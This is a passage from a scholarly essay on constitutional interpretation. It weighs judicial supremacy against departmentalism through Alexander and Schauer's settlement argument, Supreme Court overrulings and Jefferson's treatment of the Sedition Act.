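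Peabody objects, more practically, that the other branches cannot do their own work without interpreting the Constitution. The president may call Congress into session on "extraordinary Occasions", so he has to decide what counts as one. Senators who vote on his nominees need some idea of what "Advice and Consent" involves. Each branch also needs a view of its general role, beyond any list of duties.

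Judicial supremacy can accommodate much of this. The courts have said almost nothing about extraordinary occasions, and a president who interprets a clause that no court has interpreted unsettles nothing. (Peabody reads Alexander and Schauer as asking officials to hold back even there, which would be more than their argument supports.) Peabody's point that conflict among the branches protects liberty is harder to accommodate, because a branch can't check the Court's reading of its powers if it must always accept that reading. He also suggests that a constitutional understanding may go deeper when more institutions have helped to form it. Whether that is true depends on how disputes end when no court resolves them.

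### Questions that politics has closed

The political scientist Keith Whittington has argued that politicians can settle constitutional questions too. His *Extrajudicial Constitutional Interpretation* (2002) answers three objections to interpretation outside the courts, including the argument from settlement. Peabody cites the legal historian David Currie's study of 1789 to 1801, when the Supreme Court wrote opinions in only a handful of constitutional cases, while Congress and the executive resolved a great variety of constitutional issues.

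An earlier book by Whittington discussed the impeachment of Justice Samuel Chase. The Constitution lets federal judges serve "during good Behaviour" and lets Congress remove officials for serious offences. It does not say whether Congress may remove a judge because it objects to how he decides cases. Chase, a Federalist, had been openly partisan on the bench, especially in trials of the government's critics. In 1804 the House, which Jefferson's Republicans controlled, impeached him. Republicans also held 25 of the 34 Senate seats, two more than they needed to convict. But several of them voted to acquit, and no charge received more than 19 votes.

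The senators published no joint opinion, and nobody could make later Congresses follow their decision. Yet the House has never impeached another justice, and politicians came to treat the acquittal as establishing that Congress does not remove judges for their rulings. When President Donald Trump called in 2025 for the impeachment of a judge who had ruled against him, Chief Justice John Roberts replied publicly that the question had been settled for more than two centuries. No court could have settled it in the usual way, because the Supreme Court held in 1993 that it would not review how the Senate tries impeachments.

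The Chase acquittal shows that settlement does not always need a single interpreter with binding power, but it is a favourable example. The question comes up rarely, each party has reason to fear what the other would do with a looser rule, and conviction needs so many votes that a few cautious senators can preserve the custom. None of this is true of the leaflet law. Prosecutors could charge someone under it every week, and the party in power might expect most of the defendants to be its opponents.

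Neal Devins and Louis Fisher make a broader claim for politics. They argue that continuing exchange between the Court and the elected branches produces better constitutional decisions in the long run, and that better decisions make politics more stable. Alexander and Schauer call the period before any such stability "institutional anarchy", but they admit that they cannot refute the claim without research that nobody has done. Still, they doubt that the Court endangers its authority by settling questions for good, because they suspect that public acceptance depends more on what the Court decides than on how much power it claims.

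The legislative veto is a useful test. Before 1983 Congress often gave the executive a power by statute but let one or both houses cancel particular uses of it by a simple vote. In *INS v. Chadha* the Supreme Court held that Congress can change the law only by passing a bill through both houses and sending it to the president. The ruling invalidated provisions in many statutes. Congress kept writing similar provisions, many of which required an agency to get a committee's approval before spending money in a certain way. Fisher, who worked for Congress's research service, counted more than two hundred in the ten years after the ruling. Agencies usually complied, because they needed the same committees to approve their next budget.

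So a clear ruling from the Court did not end the practice. *Chadha* settled the matter in the sense that courts will refuse to enforce a legislative veto, but Congress and the agencies preferred their own arrangement. Departmentalists can say that this did no obvious harm, and that the two branches knew better than the justices what they needed from each other. A supporter of *Cooper* might answer that the arrangement harms people outside it, who may not know that a committee has a say in what an agency does.

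### How stable is the Supreme Court?

Robert Nagel, another critic, thinks that Alexander and Schauer exaggerate how much the Court settles. Its doctrines change often, as justices revise tests, add exceptions and distinguish old cases. Whittington raises the same doubt, which is serious because Alexander and Schauer argue that the Court's errors are worth tolerating because it ends disputes.

Alexander and Schauer reply that Nagel counts changes without measuring their size. They compare two supplies of household electricity. In one, the voltage is always moving, but only between 108 and 112 volts. In the other, it stays between 109.9 and 110.1 for six days out of seven, and on the seventh it is either 62 or 154. Most people would call the first supply more stable, although it changes more often. Its standard deviation is also smaller, at a little over 1 volt if the voltage is equally likely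 to be anywhere in its range, compared with about 17 for the second supply if the two extreme values are equally common. On this view, frequent small adjustments to constitutional doctrine matter less than the wide swings that Congress or a succession of presidents might produce.

Overrulings are the Court's largest changes. In 2018 the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, listed roughly 140 constitutional decisions that the Court had overruled since 1790. That is well under one per cent of the cases it had decided after argument, but most of those cases did not concern the Constitution, so the share of constitutional rulings overruled is higher. The count is also a rough minimum for the Court's mistakes, since each reversal implies at least one.

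*Apodaca*, the divided-jury case, has since joined the list. In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the Court held that state juries must be unanimous in trials for serious crimes. The justices disagreed about whether they were overruling a precedent, because some of them thought the votes in *Apodaca* had never produced one. Oregon and Louisiana had relied on *Apodaca* for 48 years.

In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Supreme Court abruptly unsettled the law on abortion. It overruled *Roe v. Wade* (1973), which had recognised a constitutional right to abortion, and a 1992 decision that had kept the core of that right. Some states banned nearly all abortions within weeks. In 1992 the justices had asked both sides to end their national division by accepting the Court's ruling. Thirty years later, a majority wrote that the earlier decisions had inflamed the division. Ruth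 Bader Ginsburg had made a similar criticism of *Roe* in 1985, before she became a justice, and Peabody cites her among the scholars who think that a supposedly final decision can prolong a dispute.

Alexander and Schauer, however, promised only an answer that people would act on, not one that everyone would agree with. For 49 years under *Roe*, states could not enforce a general ban on early abortions, and for most of that time doctors and patients could plan accordingly. By that standard *Roe* settled a great deal. But its opponents kept trying to reverse it, and they had a realistic way to do so, since they could elect presidents who would appoint different justices.

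The most recent example concerns an older precedent. In 1914 Congress provided that the president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court unanimously upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Congress relied on the decision to give similar protection to members of other bodies, including the National Labor Relations Board and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Federal Trade Commission member, without alleging any of the three grounds. Lower courts followed the precedent and ruled for her. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended that precedent after 91 years.

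The case exposes a weakness in the voltage comparison. Household voltage moves up and down around a fixed value, but constitutional doctrine can drift. The Court had struck down other limits on the president's removal power in 2010 and 2020, each time narrowing the 1935 decision but leaving it in place. Each change was moderate, but they all went the same way. Someone who measured only the size of each step would have called the law stable until the decision that ended the precedent, and someone who counted only overrulings would have missed the earlier steps.

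The Court still compares favourably with the other branches here. The Justice Department defended such limits under President Joe Biden, but in February 2025, within a month of Trump's return to office, it announced that it would stop defending several of them. If the executive had been the single interpreter, the law would have changed then, and the next president could have changed it back. The Court took sixteen months longer to change the law, and its new rule will probably outlast this administration. This is only one question, though, and it can't establish the general pattern.

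### Should the Court obey itself?

If settling constitutional questions matters more than settling them correctly, it isn't obvious why the Court should ever overrule itself. Alexander and Schauer discuss this in a long footnote and set out three rules the justices might follow.

| Rule | A precedent the justices now think mistaken | A precedent they think both mistaken and harmful | Main drawback |
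|---|---|---|---|
| The Court is bound like everyone else | It stands until an amendment | It stands until an amendment | Serious errors may last for generations |
| The Court is free to depart from its precedents | The justices may overrule it | The justices may overrule it | A settlement lasts only as long as a majority supports it |
| The Court may overrule only harmful errors | It stands | The justices may overrule it | Justices must make moral and policy judgments |

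Under the strictest rule, the Court would get one chance to read each provision correctly, and Alexander and Schauer think this sacrifices everything else to settlement. Complete freedom to overrule gives settlement too little weight. They therefore choose the rule that lets the Court overrule harmful errors, as a safety valve, although they call their support tentative and "less than wholehearted". They worry because this rule requires justices to judge whether a precedent is unjust or does damage, while the other two require them only to follow the framers or to follow precedent. Constitutional law was supposed to spare officials from arguing about such questions case by case.

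That rule would probably not restrain the Court much. Justices, like other people, usually dislike the results of precedents that they think misread the Constitution. In *Dobbs*, the majority held that *Roe* was badly wrong and damaging, while the dissenters thought that overruling it would cause the damage. Requiring harm might save an uncontroversial precedent on court procedure, but it seems unlikely to save one that people feel strongly about.

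Peabody mentions a more mechanical safeguard, requiring a vote of 6–3 or 7–2 before the Court may reverse an earlier decision. Either threshold would have kept the Court from overruling *Roe* in *Dobbs*, where six justices upheld the state's law but only five voted to overrule. A supermajority rule would protect settlements without requiring anyone to judge whether they were harmful. It would also protect bad precedents, and a later majority could presumably repeal the rule unless Congress or an amendment had imposed it.

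One good reason to let the Court reverse a settled answer, but not let a president or other official depart from it on his own, is that an overruling replaces one public answer with another. When an official makes an exception for himself, both answers are in force, and other people have to guess which he will follow next time.

But a court can only reconsider a question that somebody brings to it. A precedent that denies a right leaves people with a reason to sue, so Evangelisto Ramos could challenge *Apodaca* by appealing against his conviction. When a precedent recognises a right, there may be no such case unless the government acts against the precedent. Mississippi passed the law at issue in *Dobbs* in 2018, when the Court's decisions plainly made it unconstitutional. If the state's legislators had treated those decisions as they treated the text of the Constitution, as the broad reading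 of *Cooper* requires, they would not have passed the law, and the Court might never have had a chance to change its mind. Limits on presidential power fall in between. Slaughter's case arose because Trump disregarded the precedent, but a company under investigation could have challenged the Commission's structure, as a law firm had successfully done with another agency in 2020.

A safety valve that lets the Court correct all kinds of errors therefore depends partly on officials who do not fully accept the Court's supremacy. Alexander and Schauer could allow officials to pass a law that will take effect only if the Court changes its position, as several states did before *Dobbs*. Such a law respects the settlement because it is not yet in force, but for the same reason it gives nobody grounds to sue.

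### Deciding cases and announcing rules

All of this assumes that the Supreme Court's job is to settle questions, whereas Hartnett maintains that its job is only to decide cases. Alexander and Schauer had answered him by pointing out that the Court turns away nearly every case it is offered.

This is persuasive as far as it goes. The Court evidently chooses cases for the sake of its opinions. Under its own rules, it rarely takes a case just because a lower court misapplied a correctly stated rule, so it usually won't hear a litigant who has suffered an ordinary injustice. The justices prefer questions on which lower courts have disagreed. Since Alexander and Schauer wrote, the number of cases heard has fallen further, to about sixty a year.

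The docket does not show whom the opinions are meant to bind, however. A court that wanted only to keep the lower courts consistent with one another would choose its cases the same way. The figures therefore count against a strict version of position (b), on which an opinion binds no one. They are compatible with position (c), on which it binds other judges but not the president, so they do not establish the broader authority claimed in *Cooper*. The figures also depend on statutes, since in 1925 Congress gave the Court most of its freedom to refuse cases and could take it away.

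Alexander and Schauer attribute the Court's greater stability to its nine life members, its practice of precedent, its fixed procedures for bringing an issue forward, its written reasons, and the fact that it "cannot pick its agenda, although Congress can". The last claim is hard to reconcile with the Court's practice of taking about one case in seventy-five, which gives it considerable control over its agenda. The Court can't rule on a question that no litigant has raised, but that limit does not guarantee that the most damaging disagreements will get an answer. Two lower courts can disagree for years while the justices wait for a more suitable case.

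Alexander and Schauer think the best point in Hartnett's favour, which he does not make explicitly, is that his view of the Court's purpose would let it carry on as it does now, while theirs would require it to change a great deal. It would have to write clearer rules and see itself as managing other officials' compliance with the Constitution. Following the law professor Suzanna Sherry, they add that individual justices should often regard themselves as bound by the Court's decisions, just as they expect other officials to be. Peabody asks whether the same logic would require the Court to abolish separate concurring opinions, which few justices have shown any interest in giving up.

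Alexander and Schauer also reject the claim that this would turn the Court into an adviser. American federal courts may not give advisory opinions, which answer legal questions outside a real dispute. But Alexander and Schauer argue that any court that gives reasons for its order is already giving advice of this kind. Another solution would be a longer text that leaves less to interpret. They mention the new constitutions of South Africa and Brazil, which run to 114 and 211 pages, and note that no country then writing a constitution had chosen one as short and cryptic as the American one. The regress they describe would still apply to any questions a longer text left open.

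### Limits that officials would rather not have

Twenty years after *On Extrajudicial Constitutional Interpretation*, Schauer added a reason for preferring courts that does not depend on settlement. It starts from the observation that constitutions block good policies as well as bad ones, which Schauer illustrates at length in *The Annoying Constitution*. Alabama once allowed husbands, but never wives, to be ordered to pay alimony. The law seems to have been meant to protect women who would otherwise be poor after a divorce, and the assumption that wives were more often in need was statistically sound at the time. The Supreme Court struck it down as sex discrimination. In another case, a woman told a police officer about her husband's violence and then did not appear at his trial. The Court held that the officer's account of what she had said was inadmissible, because the accused has a right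 to confront the witnesses against him.

In both cases, the officials were trying to do something useful, and the Constitution got in their way. Schauer thinks many constitutional limits work this way, but that most are still worth having because they protect individuals against the majority or prevent harm that takes longer to appear. He then asks who can be trusted to apply them.

Schauer borrows his answer from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people try to enforce rules on themselves. A dieter who has resolved to eat no dessert will decide that tonight is a special occasion, or that refusing the cake would hurt his mother's feelings. He breaks a rule he agrees with, and he would do better if somebody else enforced it. Officials are in a worse position, because they often disagree with the rule. Few people would keep avoiding red meat if they believed their doctor was wrong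 about its dangers. Likewise, a police officer who had never heard of the case law on searches would be unlikely to invent it to restrain her own zeal. Schauer thinks it almost as unlikely that a president or a legislator would read a vague clause in a way that defeats a policy he believes in.

Schauer deliberately leaves aside the view of some departmentalists that weaker limits would be an improvement. He notes that Tushnet expects free speech protection to shrink if politicians interpret it and does not think this would necessarily be for the worse. The argument has no force against someone who holds that view until the two sides agree on how strong the limits should be.

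More generally, Schauer's argument supports judicial review better than judicial supremacy. Schauer says that departmentalism has no external enforcement mechanism, but most departmentalists accept judicial review, which is one. A president who brings a new leaflet prosecution under position (b) or (c) judges his own powers only until the defendant gets to court. The argument is stronger for conduct that seldom comes before a judge. If police search a house without a warrant and find nothing, there will be no trial at which to exclude the evidence, and the family may not have the money to sue. It matters a great deal to such people whether officials regard the Court's rulings as binding before they act.

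The argument also applies to judges. A court that is the supreme interpreter of the Constitution decides how far its own power extends, so it faces the same temptations that Schauer describes in elected officials. In 1997 he and Alexander argued that the Court was better than the other branches at defining the limits on its own power. Peabody lists scholars who doubt this, and adds that even if the Court is good at resisting majorities, that has no clear connection with settlement. An insulated court might hold to a ruling longer or provoke a longer fight.

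Whittington doubts that courts do resist majorities to the extent that this defence of them requires. The classic study is by the political scientist Robert Dahl, who concluded in 1957 that the Court is seldom out of line for long with the coalition that controls national lawmaking, mainly because presidents keep appointing new justices. Justices now serve much longer than they did when Dahl wrote, so the Court may lag further behind. The mechanism still works, though. Three of the five justices who voted to overrule *Roe* were appointed by Trump, who had said during his 2016 campaign that his appointees would do it. (The coalition that wins elections need not be a majority of the public. Polls found that most Americans opposed the decision.)

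Dahl's finding concerns national majorities, but many of the limits on Schauer's list fall on police officers, trial judges and state legislatures. The Court can hold out against these officials and legislatures with the support, or at least the tolerance, of the rest of the country. Schauer's argument is therefore strongest against Arkansas in 1958 and weakest against a president whose party has had time to fill the Court. Some of his examples do limit the national government, but one of these is *Chadha*, a ruling that Congress and the agencies have spent four decades working around.

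## The departmentalist argument, from Jefferson to the present

Departmentalists also have an argument of their own. It is much older than the settlement argument, and it starts from the text and structure of the US Constitution. It has four premises:

1. Every officer swears to support the Constitution, and the oath does not mention anyone's interpretation of it.
2. The text does not make any branch the interpreter for the others.
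3. The branches are equal, so none of them may make rules for the other two.
4. A body that alone decides the limits of its own power is a judge in its own cause.

Departmentalists conclude that each branch must interpret the Constitution for itself when it uses its own powers. Whittington told Jack Goldsmith in *Is Donald Trump a Reconstructive President?* (2025) that this became a core belief of Jefferson's party. Andrew Jackson, Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt later returned to it when they wanted to change how the country understood the Constitution.

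### The oath, the text and equal branches

Jackson based his argument on the oath of office. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) the Supreme Court had held that Congress could charter the Bank of the United States, a mostly private corporation that kept the government's money. When Congress voted in 1832 to renew the charter, Jackson vetoed the bill, partly because he thought some of its provisions unconstitutional. He wrote that each officer swears to support the Constitution "as he understands it, and not as it is understood by others". He concluded that the justices' opinions should influence Congress and the president only as far as their reasoning deserved.

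Nobody swears to support the Supreme Court, but a person can support the Constitution while deferring to someone else about its meaning. A trial judge takes the oath and then follows Supreme Court opinions that she thinks are wrong, and hardly anyone accuses her of breaking it. Whether a president should defer too depends on what the Constitution requires of presidents, which the oath does not specify. Jackson's sentence is also too broad, since state officials take an oath to support the Constitution as well. Within months South Carolina had declared two federal tariffs unconstitutional and forbidden anyone to collect them there, and Jackson threatened to use force in response.

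Jackson's veto did not need so broad a claim, since even under judicial supremacy a president may veto a bill on constitutional grounds. He spoke only of Congress and the president "when acting in their legislative capacities", and he noted that *McCulloch* had left it to Congress to judge how necessary a bank was. Senator Daniel Webster, who had argued the case for the Bank, still accused him of claiming a power to annul laws that Congress had passed and the Court had upheld. A veto does not annul a law, because the bill has not yet become one.

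In an 1815 letter to William Torrance, Jefferson wrote that there was "not a word in the Constitution" that gave judges an exclusive power to decide whether laws were valid. Alexander Hamilton had reasoned similarly about Congress in *Federalist* No. 78 (1788), an essay supporting ratification. He wrote that it "cannot be the natural presumption" that Congress's reading of its own powers binds the other branches, unless a particular provision establishes it. Departmentalists ask why the presumption should be any different for courts. Supporters of judicial supremacy can cite the same essay, where Hamilton calls interpreting the laws "the proper and peculiar province of the courts". But he added that judicial review did not make judges superior to legislators, since it assumed only that the people were superior to both.

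In his 1986 speech, Meese distinguished the Constitution from constitutional law, meaning what the Court has said about the Constitution while deciding cases. He argued that people who confused the two would have no standard by which to criticise the Court's decisions. Stith argues similarly that nobody would tolerate an official, binding interpretation of Shakespeare's plays, because an interpretation is valuable only if it is faithful to the original, and readers who can consult the original will want to correct it. But officials enforcing a law, unlike readers of *Hamlet*, get in one another's way when they disagree, which is why Alexander and Schauer want a settlement.

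But the text's silence gives departmentalism little positive support, because the Constitution does not tell each branch to interpret for itself either. If Alexander and Schauer's regress argument is right, such a clause would not have ended the dispute anyway.

Departmentalists usually quote Madison to show that the branches are equal. In *Federalist* No. 49 he wrote that the departments were "perfectly co-ordinate by the terms of their common commission", so none could claim an exclusive or superior right to settle the boundaries between them. He was explaining the reasoning behind Jefferson's proposal to let two of the three branches call a convention to correct breaches of a constitution. Madison thought the reasoning had great force but opposed frequent conventions. He argued that they would weaken respect for the government and stir up public passions, and that the legislature, with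 its many members and wide connections, would usually win. He therefore denied that any branch had the last word, but he looked to the people to resolve serious disputes and did not say in that essay that each branch should simply act on its own reading.

Spencer Roane, a Virginia judge, had attacked *McCulloch* in a series of newspaper essays, and Jefferson agreed with nearly all of them. But he understood Roane to accept that the courts had the last word among the federal branches, though not over the states. In his *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Spencer Roane* (1819), Jefferson replied that this would make the Constitution an act of suicide, because it would set up three branches to check one another and then let the only unelected one prescribe rules for the other two.

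The branches can be equal in rank without having an equal say on every question. A pardon binds judges who think it a mistake, and the Supreme Court will not review how the Senate tries an impeachment, yet nobody concludes that the president or the Senate is supreme. A defender of *Cooper* could say that interpretation is likewise the Court's speciality. But every branch has to interpret the Constitution to do its job, so the last word on its meaning gives the Court some power over vetoes, prosecutions, appointments and treaties, while the last word on pardons gives the president power only over pardons. That seems to me the soundest part of Jefferson's argument, though it shows only that the Court would be very powerful, which Alexander and Schauer might accept in exchange for settlement.

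### How Jefferson undid the Sedition Act

Jefferson's main example came from his first weeks as president. The Sedition Act of 1798 had made it a crime to publish "false, scandalous and malicious" writings against the government, Congress or the president, then John Adams. Officials arrested 25 of Jefferson's supporters under it. Ten of the cases went to trial, and all ended in conviction. The act expired the day before Jefferson took office in March 1801, but it allowed punishment to continue for offences committed while it was in force. He therefore inherited unpaid fines and at least one prosecution.

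Jefferson began with the people the courts had already sentenced. On the day of his inauguration, he promised in a letter to his distant cousin George Jefferson that the government would remit the fine of James Callender, a journalist convicted of libelling Adams. The *Papers concerning the sentences and pardoning of David Brown and James Thomson Callender* include Brown's pardon, dated 12 March, and Callender's, dated 16 March.

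Jefferson could pardon people already convicted under the Sedition Act, but William Duane, a newspaper editor, was still awaiting trial under it for an offence against the Senate. Jefferson explained to Edward Livingston in November 1801 that a president has to see that the laws are executed, and so may stop a prosecution that has no lawful basis. He considered the act "no law" and would treat it as a nullity whenever it came in the way of his functions. He ordered the prosecutor to drop the charge and start again under any other law that Duane might have broken, but the grand jury found none.

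Three years later Abigail Adams reproached Jefferson for freeing the man who had libelled her husband, John Adams. Jefferson replied in July 1804 that he had released everyone being punished or prosecuted under the Sedition Act, without asking what they had written. He thought the law was as plainly void as if Congress had ordered people to worship a golden image, and that his oath obliged him to stop its execution at every stage. Adams answered in August that she supposed the law's validity was a matter for the Supreme Court. She asked how a republic would differ from a despotism if "a Chief Majestrate can by his Will annal a Law".

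Jefferson stated his position most clearly in a September 1804 letter to Abigail Adams, which appears in *The Correspondence of Thomas Jefferson*. He argued that judges who believed the Sedition Act constitutional had a right to pass sentence, and that a president who believed it unconstitutional was bound to remit the sentence, because the Constitution gave each of them the power to do so. Neither could decide for the other. He added that the courts would become despotic if their opinions also governed the other branches.

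Adams's objection has little force against the pardons, since a president needs no reason to grant one, and Jefferson did not claim that the sentences had been unlawful when the judges passed them. It has more force against the order in Duane's case, where Jefferson declined to enforce a law that the courts had applied in every trial. If a president may do that whenever he sincerely believes a law invalid, he has something like a veto over laws that earlier presidents signed, and Congress cannot override it. Congress has since required the attorney general to tell it when the Justice Department declines to enforce or defend a provision on constitutional grounds, according to *The Practice of Executive Constitutionalism*.

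Most people now think Jefferson was right about free speech. Lee (2009) reports that the Sedition Act never came before the Supreme Court, but that in 1964 the justices remarked that the attack on its validity had "carried the day in the court of history". This is some evidence that a president can read the First Amendment better than a group of judges. But it is only one case, and Jefferson had an advantage, since the act's victims were on his side.

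### Punishment needs every branch to agree

The Sedition Act illustrates a structural benefit of departmentalism that doesn't depend on presidents being wise. Before anyone can be punished, Congress has to pass a law, the executive has to bring a charge, and a court has to convict. If each of them may refuse because it thinks the law unconstitutional, nobody goes to prison unless all three think the law valid.

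Suppose again that each branch is right 70 per cent of the time and errs independently of the others. The alternative is for Congress and the president to pass and enforce whatever the Court would allow.

| | The Court's reading binds everyone | Any branch may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| An invalid law leads to punishment | 30% | 2.7% |
| A valid law fails | 30% | 65.7% |

Letting every branch refuse cuts wrongful punishment by more than nine tenths, but it also stops about two thirds of the valid laws. If valid and invalid proposals were equally common, punishing someone under an invalid law would need to be only about 1.3 times as bad as losing a valid law to justify that loss. If nine proposals in ten were valid, it would need to be about twelve times as bad. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person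 suffer, so even the second figure is close to what some lawyers have accepted.

The assumption that the branches would make independent mistakes did not hold in 1798, when the Federalists controlled Congress and the presidency and had appointed all the federal judges. Juries were supposed to be a further safeguard, but *The Invention of First Amendment Federalism* describes Republican fears that federal marshals, who chose the jurors, would pick men who shared their politics. Samuel Chase, the justice whom the House later impeached, presided at Callender's trial. Because the three branches had the same loyalties, they gave the accused scarcely more protection than one branch would have, and relief came only after an election had put a different party in charge of the executive.

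Vetoes and pardons provide much of this benefit under judicial supremacy too. Under departmentalism, the president may also drop charges because he thinks the law unconstitutional, even after the Court has upheld it, which spares people a trial and perhaps months in jail.

The same reasoning counts against a president who wants to keep using a law that the Court has struck down. Under positions (b) and (c), he may have another leafleter arrested the week after Dana Reyes goes free. The new defendant will probably win in the end, so a conviction still requires every branch to agree, but arresting and detaining her does not. Someone who values departmentalism because it protects the accused should let the president be more lenient than the Court but not more severe. Jefferson's letters contain no such limit, since he claimed that every branch had an equal right to decide "without any regard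 to what the others may have decided".

### When someone needs the government to act

In the same letter to Roane, Jefferson cited his treatment of William Marbury, who had sued for his commission as a justice of the peace, as another use of the principle behind the pardons. Adams had signed the commission shortly before leaving office, but it was never delivered. The Supreme Court thought Marbury was entitled to it. Jefferson thought that the commission, like a deed, was not complete until delivered, and that in any case the courts could not issue orders to the president's officers. The Court held that it had no jurisdiction, so it did not order the administration to deliver the commission, and Marbury never received it.

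Callender needed only one branch on his side, but Marbury needed the branch that held his commission to agree with him, and it did not. If every branch must recognise a valid claim before the claimant gets anything, his chance of success is 34 per cent on the figures in the table. Requiring every branch to agree makes punishment rare, but it also makes it just as rare for anyone to receive protection, a licence, a pension or a vote.

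The Sedition Act left a problem of this kind. Matthew Lyon, a congressman from Vermont, had spent four months in jail and paid a $1,000 fine under the Act. He wanted the fine repaid, but money can leave the Treasury only when Congress appropriates it, so even a friendly president could not refund it on his own. Congress voted to repay the fine in 1840, nearly eighteen years after Lyon died.

A later dispute, in the early 1980s, involved far more people. The Social Security Administration was cutting off people's disability payments without evidence that their health had improved. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the agency needed such evidence. The agency obeyed the judgments for the people who had sued but announced that it would not follow the rulings for anyone else. The dispute was about a statute, not the Constitution, and the Supreme Court had not ruled on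 it, but it shows how position (b) works for people who depend on a monthly payment. Those who could find a lawyer and wait for a judge had a good chance of getting their money, while the rest had to do without until Congress changed the law in 1984.

Citizenship papers raise the same difficulty. In January 2025 President Trump issued an order based on his own reading of the Fourteenth Amendment, which holds that children born in the United States to parents who are there illegally are not automatically citizens. The order told agencies to stop issuing documents that recognised such children as citizens. Each branch's freedom to refuse does not help parents who disagree with that reading, because they need a court that can make the executive issue the documents. Protection from other people also usually requires the government to act, so a departmentalism that looks generous in a free speech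 case can be harsh in a civil rights case.

### Judges in their own cause

Departmentalists have long worried that a court with the last word would decide how far its own power extends. Madison wrote in *Federalist* No. 10 that "no man is allowed to be a judge in his own cause", because his interest would bias him. In 1788 the Anti-Federalist Brutus complained that the Constitution put no power above the judges to control their decisions. Jefferson told Roane in 1819 that if the judges had the last word, the Constitution was "a mere thing of wax" in their hands, and that impeachment, which had failed against Chase in 1805, was "not even a scare-crow". In an 1820 letter to William Jarvis, he wrote that judges were as honest as other men "and not more so", that they had the same passions for party and power, and that they held office for life.

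That may be true, but it applies at least as well to presidents. When American diplomats sent home a treaty with Britain that did not stop the British navy from seizing American sailors, Jefferson rejected it without asking the Senate. He reasoned that the Constitution requires the Senate's advice to confirm a treaty but not to refuse one. Some people blamed him for this, though later presidents have done the same. As with Marbury's commission, the president defined the limits of his own power. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), as *The Practice of Executive Constitutionalism* notes, the Supreme Court agreed that each branch must initially interpret the Constitution and that its reading of its own powers deserves great respect. But the Court would not let Richard Nixon decide for himself whether to withhold White House tapes from the criminal trial of his own aides.

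Whittington gives a further reason for suspicion. Most presidents, he says, are happy to leave constitutional questions to judges, because they can then tell disappointed supporters that the courts left them no choice. They assert their independence when they have strong political reasons to do so. If Whittington is right, presidents will claim to read the Constitution for themselves mostly when they have a large stake in the answer.

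Jefferson told Jarvis that a president or legislator who acts unconstitutionally has to face the voters, and that if the voters are not wise enough to judge, the remedy is to educate them. The voters did remove Adams in 1800. But since the Twenty-Second Amendment, a second-term president can't run again. Voters also have to judge a candidate as a whole, so they may re-elect a president for his economic record despite a constitutional abuse. They may even like the abuse if its victims are unpopular. Elections therefore protect a majority from an oppressive president better than they protect a minority.

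A departmentalist can answer that under his theory nobody is the sole judge in his own cause, since the other branches may always respond. That is a good answer where they have a chance to respond. Where they don't, the branch that acts last decides the matter, and Jefferson made this his rule. He told Torrance that the branch that "is to act ultimately, and without appeal" on a law is the rightful judge of its validity. Under this rule, a jury's acquittal ends a prosecution whatever the president thinks, a pardon ends a punishment whatever the judges think, and the Senate decides whether an official loses his post.

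Jefferson's departmentalism has settlements too. It assigns them to different branches instead of giving them all to the Court, which is a real reply to the charge of anarchy. But somebody has to decide which branch is entitled to act last. In Marbury's case the Court thought that a judge with jurisdiction could order a cabinet officer to hand over a commission, and Jefferson thought that no judge could. The rule does not settle who was right, and each side would have had the final say on its own account. Which branch acts last can also depend on speed. A government that has already put someone on a plane to another country has in effect acted last, because a later judgment may not be able to undo the removal. The executive has the most people and the most force, so a rule that favours the last actor will often favour the president.

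Jefferson admitted that the branches might reach contradictory decisions but thought prudence and public opinion would "generally produce accommodation". One of his examples was a quarrel in England between the judges, in Lord Holt's time, and the House of Commons. If he meant the dispute over voting rights in Aylesbury, as seems likely, it is an odd choice, because the Commons jailed several of the voters who had sued. His other example was the citizenship of Duane, the editor, and William Smith, a South Carolina congressman, whose circumstances he considered identical. A federal court held that Duane was not a citizen, but the House of Representatives held that Smith was and let him take his seat.

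Jefferson told Torrance that no inconvenience had followed from the conflicting decisions. To Roane he added that Duane was a Republican and Smith a Federalist, and that Federalists were in power when both decisions were made. If party loyalty explains the difference, a man's citizenship depended on which officials considered it. That reflects poorly on the judges, and it also weakens the case for letting each branch decide for itself.

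Jefferson was less sure of his position than his later admirers tend to be. He told Torrance that some able people believed the legislature alone should interpret the Constitution. He thought this view deserved respect "for its safety", because voters could replace the legislators and so encourage the other branches to keep to their own interpretation. He rejected only the view that judges had the last word.

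### Must a departmentalist obey a judgment?

Modern departmentalists agree that a president may disregard the Court's opinions when he uses his own powers, but they disagree about whether he may disregard its judgments. Meese accepted in 1986 that the executive must provide whatever enforcement a decision needs. Kevin Walsh, in *Judicial Departmentalism* (2017), defends a version of position (c), in which the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution governs within the judicial department. He argues that the courts' ordinary rules about judgments, remedies and precedent give the Court's decisions as much finality as they need.

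William Baude's *The Judgment Power* makes the historical case for obeying judgments. Baude argues that "the judicial Power", which the Constitution gives federal courts, meant the power to decide a case finally. Early judges acted on that understanding. In 1792 Congress asked the courts to assess wounded veterans' pension claims, subject to review by the secretary of war and by Congress. Several judges objected that a decision other branches could revise was not judicial. A president who refused to carry out a judgment would be revising it in the same way. Obedience also fits the arrangement Jefferson described to Abigail Adams. Judges who thought the Sedition Act valid had to accept his pardons, so a president can fairly be expected to accept their judgments.

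Paulsen, in *The Most Dangerous Branch* (1994), thinks this stops short of where the premises lead. If the oath binds a president to the Constitution itself, he argues, it makes no exception for mistaken court orders. Carrying out a judgment is also an executive act. Hamilton had written that the courts have "neither FORCE nor WILL" and depend on the executive even to make their judgments effective, which Paulsen takes as evidence of a check on them. Franklin Roosevelt came close to acting on a similar view in his first term. According to Whittington, he prepared but never delivered a speech announcing that he would defy a judgment because he had a higher duty to prevent an economic crisis.

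Hamilton's remark is weak support for Paulsen, because a court's need for help in enforcing its judgments does not give the helper a right to refuse. Paulsen's point about the oath is harder to answer if one agrees with Jackson that each officer swears to the Constitution as he understands it. But an officer who understands the Constitution to give courts the power to decide cases keeps his oath by carrying out a decision he thinks mistaken. I find this answer the most convincing, and it requires a departmentalist to give up the strongest reading of the oath.

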